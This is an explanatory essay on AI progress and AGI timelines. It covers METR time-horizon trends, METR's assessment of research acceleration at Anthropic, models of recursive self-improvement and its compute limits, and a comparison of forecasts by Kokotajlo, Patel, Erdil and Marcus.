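The second hypothesis fits the record best so far. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of ability and found strong evidence that it had on three. The best explanation was that reasoning models follow their own trend, starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's Noam Brown had given an early hint of this with a poker program. Letting it think about a hand for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. A good record up to December 2026 doesn't show that the trend will continue until AGI.

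The third hypothesis is difficult to test because people disagree about what counts as new. In early 2025 Marcus argued that reasoning models supported his view, since developers had needed a technique beyond pure language models. If he is right, the field found one necessary new method within about two years of GPT-4 and went on improving the same kind of network. Critics who still expect a long wait must therefore think the next missing method is harder to find, as Marcus does. According to Antithesis' 2026 interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he believes AGI needs better world models, better reasoning about time and space, and a way to build structured representations from raw data, and that these will take at least a decade.

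### What researchers expected in 2025

A March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

With 475 answers, chance could shift that figure by about four percentage points, so it was a clear majority of those who replied. But the wording doesn't separate the first hypothesis from the second. Someone who thought more pretraining would bring little further progress and someone who thought neural networks could not lead to AGI could both have answered "very unlikely". The survey also came before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the proofs of 2026, so it is much weaker evidence of what researchers think now than of what they thought then.

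Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". In a late 2025 interview, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers than before. He thought making everything 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform AI. His view is closest to the third hypothesis, though he expects the missing idea to be a better way for networks to learn, whereas Marcus wants to add symbols.

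### How long a task a model can finish

Much of the forecasting since then relies on a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR calls it a time horizon, and calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of software tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
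4. The model's time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only a few minutes.

METR long estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but recent growth has been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR released a revised task set with more long tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The same analysis forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the computing budget that developers can no longer expand it faster than everything else.

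Small differences in the doubling time greatly change when models would be expected to complete a month-long task. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which would take 3.8 more doublings. Models would reach that in about 15 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and in about 27 months if it doubled every seven.

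Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs, and Opus 4.6's horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was only 1 hour 10 minutes. If its risk of failure had been the same for every hour of a task, the 80% horizon would have been nearly four hours. So it must fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

It is also unclear how long a horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, wanted to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August the group saw "huge weaknesses"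 in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether growth in the horizon will speed up. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began measuring something similar from inside Anthropic. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks there, saw internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

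The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

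METR also guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence alone supports some acceleration but not a precise figure.

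The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the measurement is sound, that surprise is a reason to revise estimates further.

The index covers only "well-specified" tasks, since it consists of benchmarks with clear answers. When a task required judgement, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's own standards for employees. A company could double its progress on well-specified tasks without doing so on tasks that require judgement.

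### How a small gain could become a large one

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models can speed it up further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, worked out how much help the researchers must already be getting. The estimate by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has four steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more training computation and because they find better methods. Computation has not sped up, so methods must account for the whole acceleration. If half of normal progress comes from methods, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If two thirds does, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
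2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of computation is fixed, then doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three times, which gives four to nine times as much work.
3. The easiest discoveries come first. After several months of faster progress, researchers need even more help to keep up the pace.
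4. The current help is therefore perhaps equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12 times, but that adds little evidence. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Figures on use are also weak evidence, because they don't measure how much AI helps. For example, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

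Whether using AI to improve AI makes progress accelerate depends on how large each round of improvement is compared with the last. Suppose AI's help produces one extra point on a capability index, and the better model then produces another 0.8 points in the next period, then 0.64, and so on. The gains shrink, and their total never exceeds five points. If each round instead produces 1.2 times as much as the one before, the gains total about 26 points after ten rounds and keep growing. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, requires the second pattern to last for a long time.

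*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the cycle into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger. His view of the second link has changed least, because that link depends on whether computation limits the researchers.

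### Limits of computation and judgement

Researchers need chips to find out whether their ideas work. Davidson thinks the assessment counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless computation also grows faster. But it doesn't rule out that a shortage of computation will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so nobody can discover them by running more small experiments.

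Karthik Tadepalli argues that more computation may already explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computation for *experiments*, since faster researchers can make use of more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

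If computation stays fixed, labour has to increase 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If both increase together, each only has to double, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computation 1.37. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. This matters for the forecasts because software can be copied immediately, while chips have to be made, paid for and powered.

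Rising revenue could ease that limit for a while by paying for more computation. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. However, revenue cannot keep growing eightfold every year for long.

The other limit is work that AI does not speed up. Thomas Kwa considers research that needs both coding and other work, such as choosing which ideas to test. If the other work takes half of a researcher's time, making coding ten times faster raises the researcher's output only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would at most double it. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work suggest that choosing ideas is one of the things models do worst.

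Patel replies that a mathematician who proves many minor conjectures may add little, because the aim of mathematics is understanding. An AI company, by contrast, mainly wants to know which changes make a model better, whether or not anyone understands why, and it can often find out by running a test. A model that tries thousands of ideas and combines methods from different fields could therefore be very useful even with mediocre judgement.

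Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, because a model can learn to score well on a bad measure without improving. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested some measures that he thinks would be hard to cheat, including the loss on unseen text, the time a model takes to master an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Loss on unseen text is easy to measure, but a falling loss doesn't reliably predict new abilities. The general relativity test is much closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it would be slow and expensive to use for everyday decisions about training.

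### The forecasts

In July 2025, Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics and because he thinks AI research closely resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is best at.

Two weeks later he interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had helped correct the Chinchilla formula. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. The table shows their forecasts alongside others from 2026.

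| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | AI research is close to full automation, and progress will then speed up greatly |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI can do research whose results are easy to measure, as in mathematics |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Too little evidence that AI can keep speeding itself up with a fixed supply of computation |
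| Marcus | At least a decade to solve the remaining problems | Several basic abilities still need breakthroughs |

Some of these forecasts are about different events. "Full automation" presumably includes physical work, so it could come years after AI can match experts at desk work. Patel and Erdil therefore disagree less than their dates, 2030 and 2040, suggest. Kokotajlo and Erdil did answer the same question, about the years before 2029, and their probabilities differ by a factor of about two and a half.

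Forecasts of short timelines have also changed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their group's best-known scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to 75%. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The case for such a quick revision would be stronger if it didn't depend so heavily on one estimate with a wide range and mostly secret evidence.

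Erdil's forecast also used to be longer. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argued that intelligence is only one part of a wider transformation. The Industrial Revolution depended on engine power, but also on changes in farming, transport, law and finance that happened at about the same time.

### Where the forecasters disagree

The largest disagreement is about the feedback loop. Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether better AI can keep finding ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, through many rounds of improvement, before the gains run out. He puts the chance that it can at 10–20% over the next three years. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

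They also need an assumption about how skill at AI research turns into general ability. Patel accepts that even GPT-6 is narrow in a sense, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks general improvements would then follow in other fields. Kokotajlo similarly expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to "melt away". This is the first-step question again, but with machines looking for the missing methods. Even if Marcus or Sutton is right that AGI needs a new method, automated researchers might find it sooner than people would, so someone can accept the third hypothesis and still expect AGI soon.

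That possibility means the critics' diagnosis supports their long forecasts less strongly, but it depends on AI being able to find a new kind of method. So far, AI has mainly solved problems that people had already stated. Patel quotes Toby Ord's view that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover deep new fields. Finding an alternative to today's networks probably requires that ability, though finding better training settings may not.

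Waiting to see what happens will only partly settle whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. Suppose someone takes their probabilities that an AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 as 50% and 20%, and thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If no AI does so, the chance that Kokotajlo was right falls only to 38%. If one does, it rises to 71%. Watching the feedback loop directly would be more informative, by checking whether progress keeps speeding up at a company whose supply of computation for experiments is not growing any faster.
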